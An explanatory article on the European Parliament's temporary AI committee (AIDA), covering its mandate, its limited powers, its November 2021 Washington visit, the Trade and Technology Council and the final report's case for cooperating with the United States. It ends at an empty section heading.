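# The European Parliament's Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence (AIDA) and Its 2021 Mission to Washington

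## The special committee: what it was set up to do and what it could not do

The Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA) was a temporary committee of the European Parliament that studied artificial intelligence (AI) from September 2020 to March 2022. Its chair was Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal who had been a judge and, for a few months, interior minister before entering Parliament in 2019. The committee held hearings, issued working papers and sent six members to Washington in November 2021. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, wrote its long final report, which the full Parliament adopted in May 2022.

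The European Parliament, the EU's elected chamber, makes laws jointly with the Council, which represents the governments of the member states. Normally, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) then do most of the detailed work on the proposal in committees. AIDA looked and worked like one of these committees but had no part in the lawmaking process, which limited what its members could offer the people they met abroad.

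### How the committee came about

AIDA began as part of a bargain between party groups. According to Petitjean and Fontana's *Artificial intelligence paralyses discussions on European Parliament special committees*, the idea came from Parliament's secretary-general, Klaus Welle, and its former president Antonio Tajani, who had suggested special committees on major current issues, with the chairs going to the three largest groups. The groups settled the chairs first. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP) would chair a committee on cancer, the Socialists and Democrats (S&D) one on disinformation, and the liberal Renew Europe the one on AI.

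The groups took longer to agree on what the AI committee would cover. The S&D wanted it to deal only with AI, while Renew wanted it to cover digital affairs in general. The groups had already divided many reports on digital policy among themselves, and a broad new committee would have overlapped with them. Renew lost, and the remit that the group chairs agreed on 11 June 2020 did not cover digital business, according to Agence Europe's *Group chairs reach agreement on special committees*.

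A week later, on 18 June, MEPs created the committee by 574 votes to 41, with 72 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Decision on setting up a special committee on artificial intelligence*. It was to have 33 members and a term of twelve months from its first meeting.

At that meeting, on 23 September 2020, the members elected Tudorache by acclamation. The European Parliament's *New committee on Artificial Intelligence begins its work* names four vice-chairs: Miapetra Kumpula-Natri of Finland and Birgit Sippel of Germany, both from the S&D, and Geoffroy Didier of France and Edina Tóth of Hungary, both then in the EPP. In March 2021 Parliament gave the committee six more months, as Agence Europe's *Extension of special committees* (2021) reported, so its mandate ended on 23 March 2022.

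The committee probably had 33 full members. The founding decision gives that number, and 33 MEPs voted at the committee's last meeting. Niestadt (2022), in *Investigation into the potential of artificial intelligence in the digital age*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, gives 34. The seats were spread widely among the political groups, according to the minutes of the last meeting, the European Parliament's *Procès-verbal de la réunion du mardi 22 mars 2022* (2022). Nine of the voters came from the EPP, six from the S&D and five from Renew. The Greens, the right-wing Identity and Democracy group and the European Conservatives and Reformists had three each, The Left had two, and two MEPs belonged to no group.

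### The mandate, and where the United States came in

Parliament gave the committee four tasks:

- to analyse the future impact of AI on the EU economy, with a list of fields running from skills, employment and health to tourism, defence and e-government;
- to investigate the challenge of deploying AI, and what AI adds to business value and economic growth;
- to analyse the approach of "third countries", the EU's term for countries outside the Union, and what they could contribute to the EU's own actions;
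- to send Parliament's permanent committees an evaluation setting common EU objectives for the medium and long term, with the main steps needed to reach them.

AIDA was to start the roadmap from four papers that the Commission had published in February 2020 on Europe's digital future, data, AI, and the safety and liability questions that AI and robotics raise. Parliament also wanted a digital transition consistent with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and a "holistic approach", a phrase Rotenberg quotes from the decision in *AI Committee of European Parliament Begins Work*.

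The task concerning third countries gave AIDA a reason to study the United States, although Parliament named no country in it. Parliament asked the committee to look at what others were doing and bring back whatever was useful, but not to persuade anyone. Tudorache, the committee's chair, read the task more broadly. At the opening meeting he spoke of a chance to look at "AI diplomacy" and to support a European approach on the world scene, "alongside likeminded partners who share our values". The EU regularly uses "like-minded partners" to mean democracies that it expects to agree with it about technology, and the United States is the obvious one.

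Most of AIDA's work was nevertheless domestic. The committee questioned the commissioners responsible for the internal market and digital affairs, and held hearings on AI in the fight against cancer and climate change, in farming and in finance. It also held workshops on police use of AI and on public administration. Its working papers summarised the hearings and recorded the political groups' positions. Four months in, Ponce Del Castillo (2021), in *MEPs need to listen to more voices on artificial intelligence*, objected to the choice of speakers, arguing that civil society needed the floor and that Big Tech had had enough influence. She wrote that many in the labour movement had expected the committee to finally give workers and consumers a voice.

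### What a special committee can and cannot do

Unlike a special committee, a standing committee is permanent and works on legislation in a fixed field, such as the internal market or civil liberties. When the Commission proposes a law in that field, the committee appoints a rapporteur, the MEP who drafts its changes and negotiates them with the other political groups. The committee votes on the amendments, the full Parliament takes a position, and the rapporteur then negotiates the final wording with the Council. The resulting law binds companies and governments.

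A special committee deals with a single subject and lasts twelve months unless Parliament extends it. It "cannot adopt legislative texts", according to the European Parliament's *Parliament sets up special and inquiry committees and a permanent subcommittee*, published on the day Parliament voted to set up AIDA. AIDA also had a rapporteur, amendments and a final vote, but it produced an own-initiative report, which Parliament writes without a legislative proposal in front of it. When the full Parliament adopts such a report, it becomes a resolution, which states Parliament's opinion but does not oblige anyone to act on it.

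Parliament has a stronger tool under the EU treaties. A majority of its members can formally ask the Commission to propose a law, and the Commission must give its reasons if it declines. AIDA's report was not such a request. Before Parliament created the committee, Petitjean and Fontana had described its planned powers as limited to non-legislative own-initiative reports.

The MEPs who wrote AIDA's mandate included two clauses to protect Parliament's standing committees. The full legal text, whose Polish edition is the European Parliament's *Powołanie komisji specjalnej ds. cyfryzacji i sztucznej inteligencji* (2021), sent AIDA's recommendations to those committees, which would follow them up where necessary. It also let the committees keep all their powers, staff and resources for passing and monitoring EU law, and barred AIDA from duplicating them. AIDA's recommendations could therefore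 become law only if the standing committees chose to take them up.

The committee still had some use. Research Professional News' *Special committees are the European Parliament's "agile" lobbying tool* used AIDA as its leading example of influence without formal power, because the committee's advice had prompted Parliament to call for more investment in AI research. "Lobbying tool" seems about right, though Parliament's call did not itself provide any funding.

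AIDA was also separate from Parliament's delegation for relations with the United States, a permanent group of MEPs that keeps in touch with Congress, mainly through regular meetings known as the Transatlantic Legislators' Dialogue. The delegation covers the whole relationship, from trade to defence, while AIDA was temporary and dealt only with AI. Tudorache sat on both. Neither body could negotiate for the EU. The Commission usually does that, on instructions from the Council, and Parliament's formal role in most important agreements is to accept or reject the finished text.

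### The AI Act as a test

The Commission's proposal for the AI Act tested these limits in April 2021, seven months into AIDA's term. The proposal dealt directly with the committee's subject and would set obligations that grow with the risk of a given use of AI. Tudorache welcomed it the same day and called for lighter burdens on start-ups and industry and stronger protection for citizens, including against the use of AI by public authorities.

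AIDA could not make any of those changes itself. Parliament's statement on the proposal, republished by IEU Monitoring, described the committee's role as leading a "horizontal debate", meaning one that cut across policy fields, to feed into the work on the law. The law would follow the ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament and the Council must agree on the text. A year later, Niestadt likewise described AIDA's report as complementing the Commission's proposal, which Parliament and the Council would deal with as lawmakers.

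The right to amend went to two standing committees, Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) and Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE). They worked jointly, with Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, as rapporteur for IMCO and Tudorache as rapporteur for LIBE. Their joint draft report came out in April 2022, about a month after AIDA's mandate had ended.

AIDA had no power to amend the AI Act, but its chair, Tudorache, and another member, Benifei, became the two MEPs with the most say over Parliament's version of it. Both brought experience from a year and a half of AIDA hearings, and Tudorache had also talked to foreign governments about AI. It is hard to measure how much of the committee's thinking reached the law through them. When Americans met the committee in 2021, Tudorache could explain the proposed law and pass on what he heard, but he could not draft changes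 to it until he became a rapporteur.

### The call for a permanent committee

Parliament did not replace AIDA with a standing committee on AI, and the older committees continued to handle the subject. In 2026, IMCO and LIBE again voted jointly, this time on changes to the AI Act called the "AI Omnibus", as the ECR Group's *ECR backs AI Omnibus but warns* shows.

In June 2026, 45 MEPs asked for a standing committee instead. They sent their letter, *Request for the Establishment of a Standing Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Guzenina, Picierno, Negrescu and colleagues, 2026), to Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, and the chairs of the political groups. Five signatories were vice-presidents of Parliament. The 45 came from the EPP, the S&D, Renew and The Left, except for one MEP who sat with no group. The letter followed a debate on 19 May in which the main groups had warned against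 relying on foreign companies for advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (Agence Europe, *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*).

They argued mainly that Europe risked depending on others for a technology central to its economy and security. The United States and China were competing for leadership in AI, they wrote, while Europe trailed in investment, infrastructure and industrial scale despite its strength in research. They also worried about jobs, medical data and autonomous weapons. They expected a permanent committee on AI and robotics to monitor the technology, strengthen parliamentary oversight, help form a European strategy and allow "timely adaptation of the regulatory framework".

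AIDA had already done much of the monitoring and strategy work within its eighteen months. A standing committee would be permanent and might also have a role in legislation. The signatories promised that it would not displace the work of existing committees, which leaves open whether it would ever take charge of a law like the AI Act or only coordinate the committees that do. They listed precedents from the Council of Europe, Singapore, Canada and Australia but did not mention AIDA, although the Australian precedent was a similar temporary committee.

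Neither Metsola nor the group chairs appear to have answered in public. On 12 November 2026 Parliament adopted a resolution, by 405 votes to 133 with 60 abstentions, that included a more modest idea. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026) describes an "AI observatory", an administrative unit that would support the existing committees at no extra cost. This would give MEPs more staff work on AI without creating a new committee.

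### Europe and the United States, 2020–2021

On 16 July 2020, four weeks after Parliament created AIDA, the EU's Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield, the main arrangement for sending personal data to the United States. Privacy Shield had let American companies receive Europeans' data once they pledged to follow a set of privacy principles. In the judgment, known as Schrems II after the Austrian privacy campaigner Maximilian Schrems, the Court held that American surveillance law let the authorities access that data beyond what was strictly necessary, and that Europeans had no adequate way to challenge this before an independent body. Companies could still use standard contract clauses approved by the Commission, but they now had to check whether the clauses gave real protection in the country receiving the data. The ruling made the legal position much less certain for any company that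 moved personal data across the Atlantic to build or run AI systems.

The election of Joe Biden that November changed the mood. On 2 December 2020 the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief published a plan for a fresh start with Washington. They offered to begin work on a transatlantic AI agreement, though they had no draft text. They hoped the agreement could serve as a model for regional and global standards in line with both sides' values. They also proposed a joint council on trade and technology.

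EU and American leaders launched the Trade and Technology Council (TTC) at a summit in Brussels in June 2021, and it first met in Pittsburgh on 29 September. Three members of Biden's cabinet, including Secretary of State Antony Blinken, chaired it with two vice-presidents of the Commission, Margrethe Vestager and Valdis Dombrovskis. In a joint statement (White House, 2021), the two sides said they intended to develop AI that is "innovative and trustworthy" and respects human rights. They set up ten working groups. The group on technology standards covered AI, and the group on the misuse of technology was to address social scoring (rating people by their behaviour) and work on joint projects for trustworthy AI.

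This was much looser than an AI agreement. Both governments said in the statement that the TTC would leave their "regulatory autonomy" intact, so the council's discussions did not require either to change its rules. Talks on a successor to Privacy Shield continued separately.

The TTC was also a meeting of executive officials. Its founders promised to consult business, trade unions, non-profit organisations, academics and others in civil society, but did not list elected legislators. AIDA's members were in Washington less than five weeks after the Pittsburgh meeting.

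## The visit to Washington, 1–4 November 2021

### What Americans had told the committee beforehand

Eight months before the trip, on 1 and 4 March 2021, AIDA held a hearing on AI and foreign policy with Parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee and its defence subcommittee. Two of the eleven speakers were American. Robin Kelly, a Democratic congresswoman from Illinois, spoke on the first day. Gilman Louie spoke on the second, as a member of the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), which advised Congress on AI in security and defence.

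Kelly sounded much like a European regulator. According to the committee's summary, *The External Policy Dimensions of AI* (European Parliament, 2021), she told MEPs that AI systems were least accurate at classifying people who were older, darker-skinned or female. She blamed bad data sets and real-world prejudice, which often enter algorithms unintentionally. She said technology companies could not "hide behind the shield of stifling innovation" to escape all regulation, and that anything illegal elsewhere is also illegal in an algorithm.

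She also said that members of Congress had worked with the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, on priorities for a national AI strategy, and that several of these had become law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence bill. The EU, by contrast, was preparing one general law on AI. A Commission official told the same hearing that this law would leave out military uses because its legal basis did not allow it to cover them.

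MEPs had little time to question Kelly. The European Parliament's minutes, *Audition commune sur la dimension politique extérieure de l'IA* (2021), show that she left for other work about an hour after the meeting opened. Five MEPs had spoken by then, and seven more spoke after she left.

Louie proposed a permanent forum, a high-level Strategic Dialogue on Emerging Technologies, to build agreement on ethics and strengthen democratic values. He acknowledged that the transatlantic relationship had its difficulties. The NSCAI had already recommended to Congress such a dialogue with the EU and a wider technology coalition of democracies. A report by the majority on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had made a similar argument in November 2020, partly out of concern about falling behind China. Three months after the hearing, EU and American leaders launched the TTC, which was close to the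 forum Louie had proposed but also covered trade.

AIDA held another session on transatlantic cooperation on 23 April 2021, jointly with Parliament's delegation for relations with the United States. The session covered quantum computing, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster than ordinary computers. The European Parliament's *Procès-verbal* (2021) lists the chairman of IBM Europe, a Commission official, two physicists working in Germany and the founder of Pasqal, a French quantum computing company. Nobody from Congress or the US government spoke.

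### Who travelled and what they wanted to discuss

Six AIDA members were in Washington from Monday 1 to Thursday 4 November, according to Mangin's news report *Delegation of MEPs to Washington reiterate need for human-centric regulation*. Tudorache led them. A week later he told the full Parliament that the committee had wanted to make this trip since the start of its mandate, according to the European Parliament's verbatim record, *Relato integral dos debates* (2021).

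The pandemic probably explains much of the thirteen-month delay before the visit. In *Trade MEPs discuss effective joint actions in the United States*, Bernd Lange described his own committee's visit that week as one of the first since the vaccination campaign. By November AIDA had less than five months left, and Voss had already drafted its final report. The European Parliament's *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2021) is dated 2 November, the second day of the visit, so anything the six members learned in Washington would have had to be added later as amendments.

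Parliament's press notice, republished by IEU Monitoring, listed three subjects for the visit:

- AI and the newly launched TTC;
- AI and transatlantic data flows and data sharing;
- how far the US government and its federal agencies had adopted AI.

The 2020 Schrems II judgment had made the second subject pressing. The third fitted AIDA's mandate, which covered e-government and required the committee to learn from countries outside the EU. The notice does not name any of the agencies.

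Tudorache described the purpose more broadly. He said the delegation had set out to start a dialogue with Congress on AI and the impact of "frontier tech", and that the launch of the TTC a few weeks earlier had widened the conversation to standards, research, data governance and joint projects.

Only two of the six travellers can be named with confidence, Tudorache and Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques, a Portuguese Socialist who told Parliament on 11 November that she had been part of the delegation. Voss's participation is unconfirmed. He and Tudorache were to brief journalists together on 9 November about the draft report and the trip, but he had reason to be there as rapporteur, and the press notice does not identify him as a member of the delegation. Kumpula-Natri, one of AIDA's vice-chairs, spoke about the TTC in the 11 November debate and did not mention having been in Washington.

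Leitão-Marques also gave the fullest account of whom the delegation met. In the European Parliament debate, she listed members of Congress, White House staff, the State and Commerce departments, "stakeholders" and several think tanks, but named no individual or organisation. The stakeholders may well have included technology companies, but none could be identified. It is also unclear whether the delegation saw Kelly or Louie again.

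A mission report or programme would normally settle these questions, but neither appears to be publicly available. AIDA met on 8 and 9 November, the week after the visit. The European Parliament's *Projet d'ordre du jour* (2021) for 9 November lists Voss's draft report but not the Washington visit, though Tudorache could have spoken about the trip during the chair's announcements. The European Parliament's *Projet d'ordre du jour* (2021) for 30 November lists the minutes of the 9 November meeting for approval, so they exist, but they do not seem to be online. On 30 November the committee approved older minutes instead and held a hearing on bias in AI. The European Parliament's *Procès-verbal* (2021) of that day does not mention the visit.

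### What the delegation said afterwards

Tudorache told the press that the delegation had "emphasised the European push for human-centric regulation for the digital domain". EU politicians call AI "human-centric" if it serves people and respects their rights. Tudorache also said that the MEPs had concentrated on "identifying areas of potential regulatory convergence", where the EU and the US could bring their rules or technical standards closer together without making them identical. Mangin adds that the MEPs raised the risks of future AI development, but does not say which areas of convergence they found.

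Technical standards were evidently one of them. According to Table.Media's *AIDA chairman sees opportunities in TTC for common AI standards* (2021), Tudorache considered common AI standards a central part of the TTC's work and expected officials to discuss them in its working group on technology standards. A technical standard sets out in detail how to do something, such as test a system's accuracy or document its training data. Common standards were a more realistic aim than a common AI law because two jurisdictions can use the same standard even if their laws differ.

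Tudorache told Parliament that even here Europeans prepared standards from the top down, while Americans worked from the bottom up, "co-creating together with the industry". The two sides also disagreed about how urgently to regulate digital platforms, and in what form. Tudorache wanted the EU to work more with business, which would not have pleased critics of Big Tech's influence such as Ponce Del Castillo. He thought the Americans, in turn, could draw on the Commission's experience of drafting digital laws.

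Leitão-Marques was more cautious. She said that Europeans and Americans agreed on speeding up innovation and even on the values they needed to protect. But she saw a great distance between them on the legal instruments for doing so, such as equivalent protection for personal data and the risk-based approach to AI in the Commission's proposed AI Act. She hoped for common solutions that "did not have to be exactly the same".

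In the same debate, Vestager, speaking for the Commission, said that the first result of its work on AI had been agreement on a risk-based approach. Both statements can be true, because two governments can agree that risky uses deserve the most attention and still disagree about whether a law should bind the companies responsible. Leitão-Marques's version is probably the better guide to how close the two systems were in late 2021, because she was talking about legal instruments and Vestager about a way of thinking.

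Neither she nor Tudorache mentioned any commitment by the Americans they met. Both had some reason to present the trip as worthwhile, and no American participant appears to have published an account to compare with theirs.

### The trade committee's visit on the same days

A delegation from Parliament's Committee on International Trade (INTA), led by the German Social Democrat Lange, was also in Washington from 1 to 4 November. Like AIDA's, it had six members and discussed the TTC, so the two visits are easy to confuse.

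INTA's visit is much better documented. *Readout of Ambassador Jayme White's Meeting with the International Trade Committee* (2021), from the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), lists all six members: Lange, Danuta Hübner, Liesje Schreinemacher, Hervé Juvin, Dominik Tarczyński and Helmut Scholz. On 2 November they met White, the deputy trade representative. Katherine Tai, the trade representative, joined them at the start. They discussed steel and aluminium tariffs, on which the EU and the US had reached a deal two days earlier, as well as the TTC, climate and the World Trade Organization.

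In a closing statement published by European Interest, Lange said that his delegation had met the House Ways and Means Committee and other members of Congress, 16 in total. He said it had also met officials from the White House and the Commerce Department, the US Chamber of Commerce, and the new leadership of the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation. His account does not show whom AIDA met. Both delegations spoke to people from the White House and the Commerce Department, but it is unclear whether they shared any of those meetings.

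Schreinemacher was a substitute member of AIDA and had spoken at its March hearing, but she travelled with the trade committee (INTA). When she told Parliament on 11 November that "we" had met members of Congress, officials and businesses in Washington, she was describing INTA's trip, not AIDA's.

A third group, from the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy, was also in Washington that week. One of its members, Dragoș Pîslaru, a Romanian liberal like Tudorache, told the European Parliament that the Americans had been open and welcoming but that the immediate aims of several TTC working groups seemed unclear. He said the supply chain working group was still mapping problems and exchanging information.

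Even at the time, AIDA's trip attracted less notice than that of the trade committee (INTA). *This week in the European Parliament* (Rogal, 2021), a preview of the committee missions under way, covered INTA's visit to Washington in some detail but did not mention AIDA's.

### The demand for parliamentary oversight

Tudorache began asking for a role for legislators the day after the Pittsburgh meeting. In a statement republished by IEU Monitoring, he welcomed the TTC but noted that it operated "at the executive level". He wanted to add a parliamentary dimension, in which the European Parliament and Congress would do "structured work on regulatory convergence". He also wanted the two sides to fund ambitious joint technology projects.

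Other MEPs had similar views. In early October Parliament adopted a resolution on relations with the United States that called for "enhanced inter-parliamentary cooperation", according to Agence Europe's *MEPs approve report on future of transatlantic relations*. On 26 October the trade committee questioned the TTC's two European co-chairs, Vestager and Dombrovskis, and invited the chairs of three other committees, including Tudorache. "How could we be involved in the TTC?" he asked, according to Agence Europe's *Margrethe Vestager and Valdis Dombrovskis reassure European Parliament* (2021). Socialist and Green members joined him.

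The MEPs worried most immediately about laws they were still writing. The AI Act and two major laws on online platforms and digital markets were before Parliament. If the Commission promised American officials a softer approach, MEPs might find out only later. The European Parliament's *MEPs welcome EU-US cooperation in the Trade and Technology Council* records that they asked how the TTC would avoid any revision of EU rules, and how legislators, businesses and civil society could take part openly. The headline of Table.Media's *TTC should not become a brake for EU regulation* (2021) expressed the same concern more bluntly. Vestager replied to the MEPs that the TTC would coordinate the two sides' approaches but not harmonise their laws.

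Dombrovskis added, presumably to reassure the MEPs, that the TTC would not lead to a new trade agreement. But without an agreement to vote on, the MEPs had less power. Parliament can reject trade agreements, which gives the Commission a reason to keep it informed during negotiations. The TTC was going to produce joint statements and shared working methods, which do not need Parliament's approval.

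Several MEPs also remembered the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), a trade agreement that the EU and the United States negotiated from 2013 to 2016 but never concluded. In the European Parliament debate of 11 November, Lange and Tonino Picula both said they had learned from TTIP to insist on openness. Scholz, a German member of The Left who had just been in Washington with Lange, recalled that TTIP's plans for regulatory cooperation had drawn much of the public criticism, and said the same idea was now back without a trade agreement.

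The TTC may need supervision even though it takes no binding decisions, because its officials can still influence legislation. Lange himself called it a discussion forum, and Tiziana Beghin, a non-attached Italian MEP, asked what the participants' commitments were worth if they were not binding. Vestager said that the two sides would first align their thinking on AI and then try to develop common tools for checking whether systems met shared principles. If they succeeded, an MEP who wanted a different test in the AI Act would have to argue against one that the Commission had already worked out with Washington.

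AIDA's delegation took the demand to Washington. In its press notice on the visit, Parliament referred to the need for a "formal inter-parliamentary dimension" to oversee what the TTC produced. Tudorache said afterwards that the MEPs had made the point "very forcefully", and that legislators from both sides should jointly exercise "oversight and political guidance". Mangin describes the proposal as an approach shared between the European Parliament's own committees, but Tudorache clearly wanted Congress involved too. How members of Congress answered him could not be established. Lange reported a "joint interest" in democratic scrutiny of the TTC, but he was describing his own delegation's meetings.

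MEPs had different aims. Kumpula-Natri announced that the committees concerned had agreed to set up a subcommittee to follow the TTC, which Parliament could do on its own. Geert Bourgeois, a Belgian conservative, wanted cooperation between the two legislatures to go beyond the existing Transatlantic Legislators' Dialogue. Tudorache's plan was closer to Bourgeois's and needed Congress to agree.

The Commission offered much less. Dombrovskis promised to give Parliament information. Vestager said that the TTC must not prejudge Parliament's opinions, and named three ways for MEPs to be involved: a public website with TTC documents, meetings with committee chairs such as the one on 26 October, and debates like the current one. She was willing to discuss with MEPs the preparations for the next TTC meeting, in whatever format Parliament chose, but she did not offer them a place at the meeting. According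 to Bernd Lange's *Transatlantic update*, legislators on both sides of the Atlantic hoped to attend it, "even if informally".

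## The final report's case for working with the United States

Voss's final report has 304 numbered paragraphs. About twenty concern the United States directly, and most of those compare American AI with Europe's, usually to Europe's disadvantage. Only a few ask for cooperation. The committee never set out its reasons for cooperating in one place, but a reader can piece them together from the European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2022). With the paragraph numbers in brackets, the argument runs:

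1. The EU has fallen behind the United States and China in AI (3, 116–119).
2. Whoever leads in the technology will set the rules and standards that others must follow (6, 8).
3. Some of those who might set them are not democratic (50, 102, 294).
4. The United States shares the EU's values (48).
5. The EU should therefore cooperate with the United States while acting as a "global standard-setter" itself (8, 265, 266, 294, 296).

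A global standard-setter is a power whose rules others adopt. Companies may follow its rules to enter its market, other governments may copy its laws, or international bodies may adopt its technical standards. The committee used the term loosely for all three without defining it. It also said little about how the EU could set the world's standards while agreeing on them with Washington.

### How far behind Europe was

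AI received much less funding in the EU than in the United States or China. In 2019, venture capital and private equity funding for AI came to €12.6 billion in the United States, €4.9 billion in China and €2.8 billion in the EU. Public investment was about €1 billion a year in the EU, compared with €5.1 billion in the United States and up to €6.8 billion in China. Many of the world's 100 leading AI companies had their headquarters in the United States and only a few in the EU (Voss had counted four in his draft).

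Some of these figures are questionable. The committee put the EU's share of yearly equity investment in AI and blockchain at €1.75 billion, which is less than its figure for venture capital and private equity alone, though it should be larger. It also reported that the EU had invested between €7.9 billion and €9 billion in AI in 2019, presumably including private investment. The committee cited 5G coverage as well (76% of people in the United States, 25% in the EU), which is weak evidence about AI.

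Europe did better in research, producing 26% of high-value AI publications, and the committee thought it strong in industrial software and robotics. Voss's European Parliament draft of 2 November 2021 placed the EU behind the United States and China "in virtually every category". The final report made this easier to defend by changing the wording to "many categories".

MEPs noted that American companies led in cloud computing and high-performance computing, but they described AI as able to solve only clearly defined tasks in niches such as chess or image recognition. They were right about the American lead, but probably underestimated how much it would matter, as ChatGPT came out less than seven months after the plenary vote.

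### Whether the leader sets the standards

MEPs found the EU behind in the technology but ahead in regulating it, and hoped that the AI Act would bring a "first-mover advantage" in setting international standards. In the draft, Voss had called this the "Brussels effect" and gave the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, as the model. This account conflicts with the MEPs' warning that if the EU did not act quickly, it would "end up having to follow rules and standards set by others". If a large market can get its rules adopted abroad without leading in the technology, falling behind does not by itself deprive the EU of influence over standards.

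The committee partly answered this by tying the EU's ability to shape rules abroad to the competitiveness of its AI industry. A market that AI companies could ignore would indeed have little influence, but the EU, with about 450 million people, was far from being such a market.

The committee attributed China's influence on standards to international agreements rather than technical leadership. The Chinese government had signed agreements on standards and cooperation with 52 countries through the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of investment abroad. MEPs considered several of the standards incompatible with human rights, particularly those on government surveillance. Voss also noted in the draft that Chinese nationals had taken leading positions in the three largest international standards organisations, but the final report omits this.

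China had gained this influence through diplomacy and by attending meetings, which Europeans can also do. The committee asked for better support for academics, civil society and small companies that take part in standards bodies. In a longer version of his draft, Voss had explained that they needed it because travel is expensive and the work brings little recognition. Allies are useful in these bodies because national delegations vote. This is a better reason for working with the United States than the general claim that leaders set standards, and the committee could have emphasized it more.

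### Whether the United States shares the EU's values

MEPs welcomed the TTC and wrote of "our common values" without defining them. Elsewhere they hoped that "like-minded democracies" would shape the international debate on AI together. Voss's draft had said "democratic nations" in that passage. The new wording is narrower, since a country can be democratic without agreeing with the EU about technology.

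The committee's description of American policy only partly supports the idea of common values. The US government had announced ten principles for trustworthy AI, and the Biden administration was planning a bill of rights to limit harm from AI. But the United States had no general law on digital matters, and the ten principles were very broad, so that each federal agency could write its own rules. MEPs expected the American approach to "remain market-driven". They also traced the principles to a 2019 "American AI Initiative Act", which was actually an executive order that Congress had not voted on.

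Personal data was the hardest issue. MEPs evidently did not think shared values would settle it, and they wanted any new decision allowing transfers to the United States to comply with "every aspect" of the Schrems II judgment on American surveillance.

The claim is reasonable if it means only that both sides believe in democracy and individual rights. In that sense, it mostly contrasts them with China, whose government MEPs accused of exporting surveillance practices and censorship. Sharing those beliefs does not mean that Europeans and Americans want the same law on AI. Leitão-Marques had made much the same distinction when she came back from Washington.

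### Partner, competitor and home of the platforms

The committee treated the United States as a partner on standards and a competitor for investment and talent. Its passages on markets describe the country mainly as the home of the dominant technology platforms. MEPs complained that these companies controlled access to markets and captured the value of Europeans' data, and that their profiling of users put democracy at risk. American companies had also bought several European digital firms. Voss's draft put the number of AI company acquisitions in 2020 at 130 by American firms, 30 by European firms and three by Chinese firms.

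In the draft, Voss warned that the EU could become "a digital colony of China, the US and other states". The committee was unwilling to be so blunt and removed the phrase, but Voss went on using it. In the final plenary debate he said that Europeans who gave up leadership would resign themselves to being "digital colonies" of those "who don't share our values", according to Science|Business' *Parliament gives EU a push to move faster on artificial intelligence* (2022). If Americans do share those values, the warning no longer applied to the United States.

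The amendments made the text friendlier to the United States but more critical of its companies. In the draft, Voss had blamed digital manipulation on "authoritarian states and their proxies", to which the final report adds "some corporate actors". Voss had also accused "non-European corporations" of taking Europe's best ideas and talent, whereas the final report specifies that most of the leading platforms are "currently US-based".

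One can reconcile these positions by separating the American government from American business. The EU can agree on technical standards with Washington while using competition law against the platforms. In the same report, MEPs welcomed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's planned law on the largest platforms.

In practice, it is harder to separate cooperation with Washington from efforts to restrain technology companies. The committee proposed a transatlantic working group on AI that would include the private sector, so companies that the EU wanted to restrain could help write the common standards. American officials might also see EU rules on platforms as an attack on American industry. MEPs acknowledged that technology companies have customers, shareholders and staff in many countries and do not clearly belong to any one of them. They did not say how this should affect cooperation with Washington.

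### What the committee asked for, and what changed after the visit

Voss's draft exists in two versions. The official one, dated 2 November 2021, leaves out many recommendations that Voss had to cut to meet a length limit. He announced that he would bring them back as amendments on 6 December. He put the complete version, a European Parliament document dated 9 November, on his own website. The official draft has one paragraph on international cooperation, compared with eight in the complete draft, and does not mention the TTC.

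| Subject | Voss's drafts, November 2021 | Final report, April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance with like-minded partners | An alliance to overcome differences in regulation (both versions) | An alliance to establish common regulatory standards (265) |
| TTC | A platform for compatible standards and secure supply chains (complete version only) | A possible forum for global AI rules, joint investment and research, and coordination in international institutions (48) |
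| Legislators | No request | A role in the TTC for the European Parliament and Congress (265) |
| Transatlantic working group on AI | Government, business and civil society, to work on common standards and ethical guidelines (complete version only) | The same, with standards organisations added (266) |
| Long-term forum | No request, but close cooperation with the United Kingdom (complete version only) | A lasting platform on AI, digital and trade issues, based on the TTC and open to other like-minded partners (266) |
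| Data transfers | A workable replacement for Privacy Shield, with the necessary safeguards and simpler transfers (complete version only) | Full compliance with the GDPR, the Charter of Fundamental Rights and the Schrems II judgment, and simpler transfers (159) |
| Definition of AI | Align it with work by like-minded democracies in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries (both versions) | Take the OECD's concepts as "inspiration" (132) |
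| Technical standards | Avoid discrepancies with international standards (complete version only) | Give priority to the EU's own standards and use international ones as a reference (124) |
| Defence | Consider AI cyber counter-strikes in close cooperation with NATO (both versions); keep European forces able to operate with American ones (complete version only) | Work with NATO on cyber defence and ask its members to support rules on military AI (293); agree on a framework for AI weapons with like-minded partners (287) |

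The complete draft makes it unlikely that the working group and the praise for the TTC came out of the visit, although comparing only the official draft with the final report might suggest that they did. In the official draft, Voss mentioned the dropped paragraphs, so he had probably written them by 2 November, while the delegation was still in Washington. He could have revised them during the following week.

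The request for a role for Congress is the part of the final report most likely to have come from the visit. It is missing from both drafts, and the delegation had pressed the idea in Washington. But Tudorache had been calling for it since September and could have asked for the amendment without making the trip. The same applies to joint investment and research, since he had also asked for jointly funded technology projects in September.

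Other changes made the text less accommodating to the United States. Voss had wanted to spare companies and researchers from assessing foreign law each time they sent personal data abroad. The final report asks only for more guidance on such transfers, and it sets stricter conditions for a successor to Privacy Shield.

The change on technical standards may matter most. Tudorache hoped for regulatory convergence, which depended largely on common standards. The committee asked for a transatlantic group to work on these, but it also wanted the EU to develop its own standards first, whereas Voss had warned against departing from international ones. A company selling AI systems on both sides of the Atlantic would have gained more from Voss's version.

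### Objections to the committee's approach

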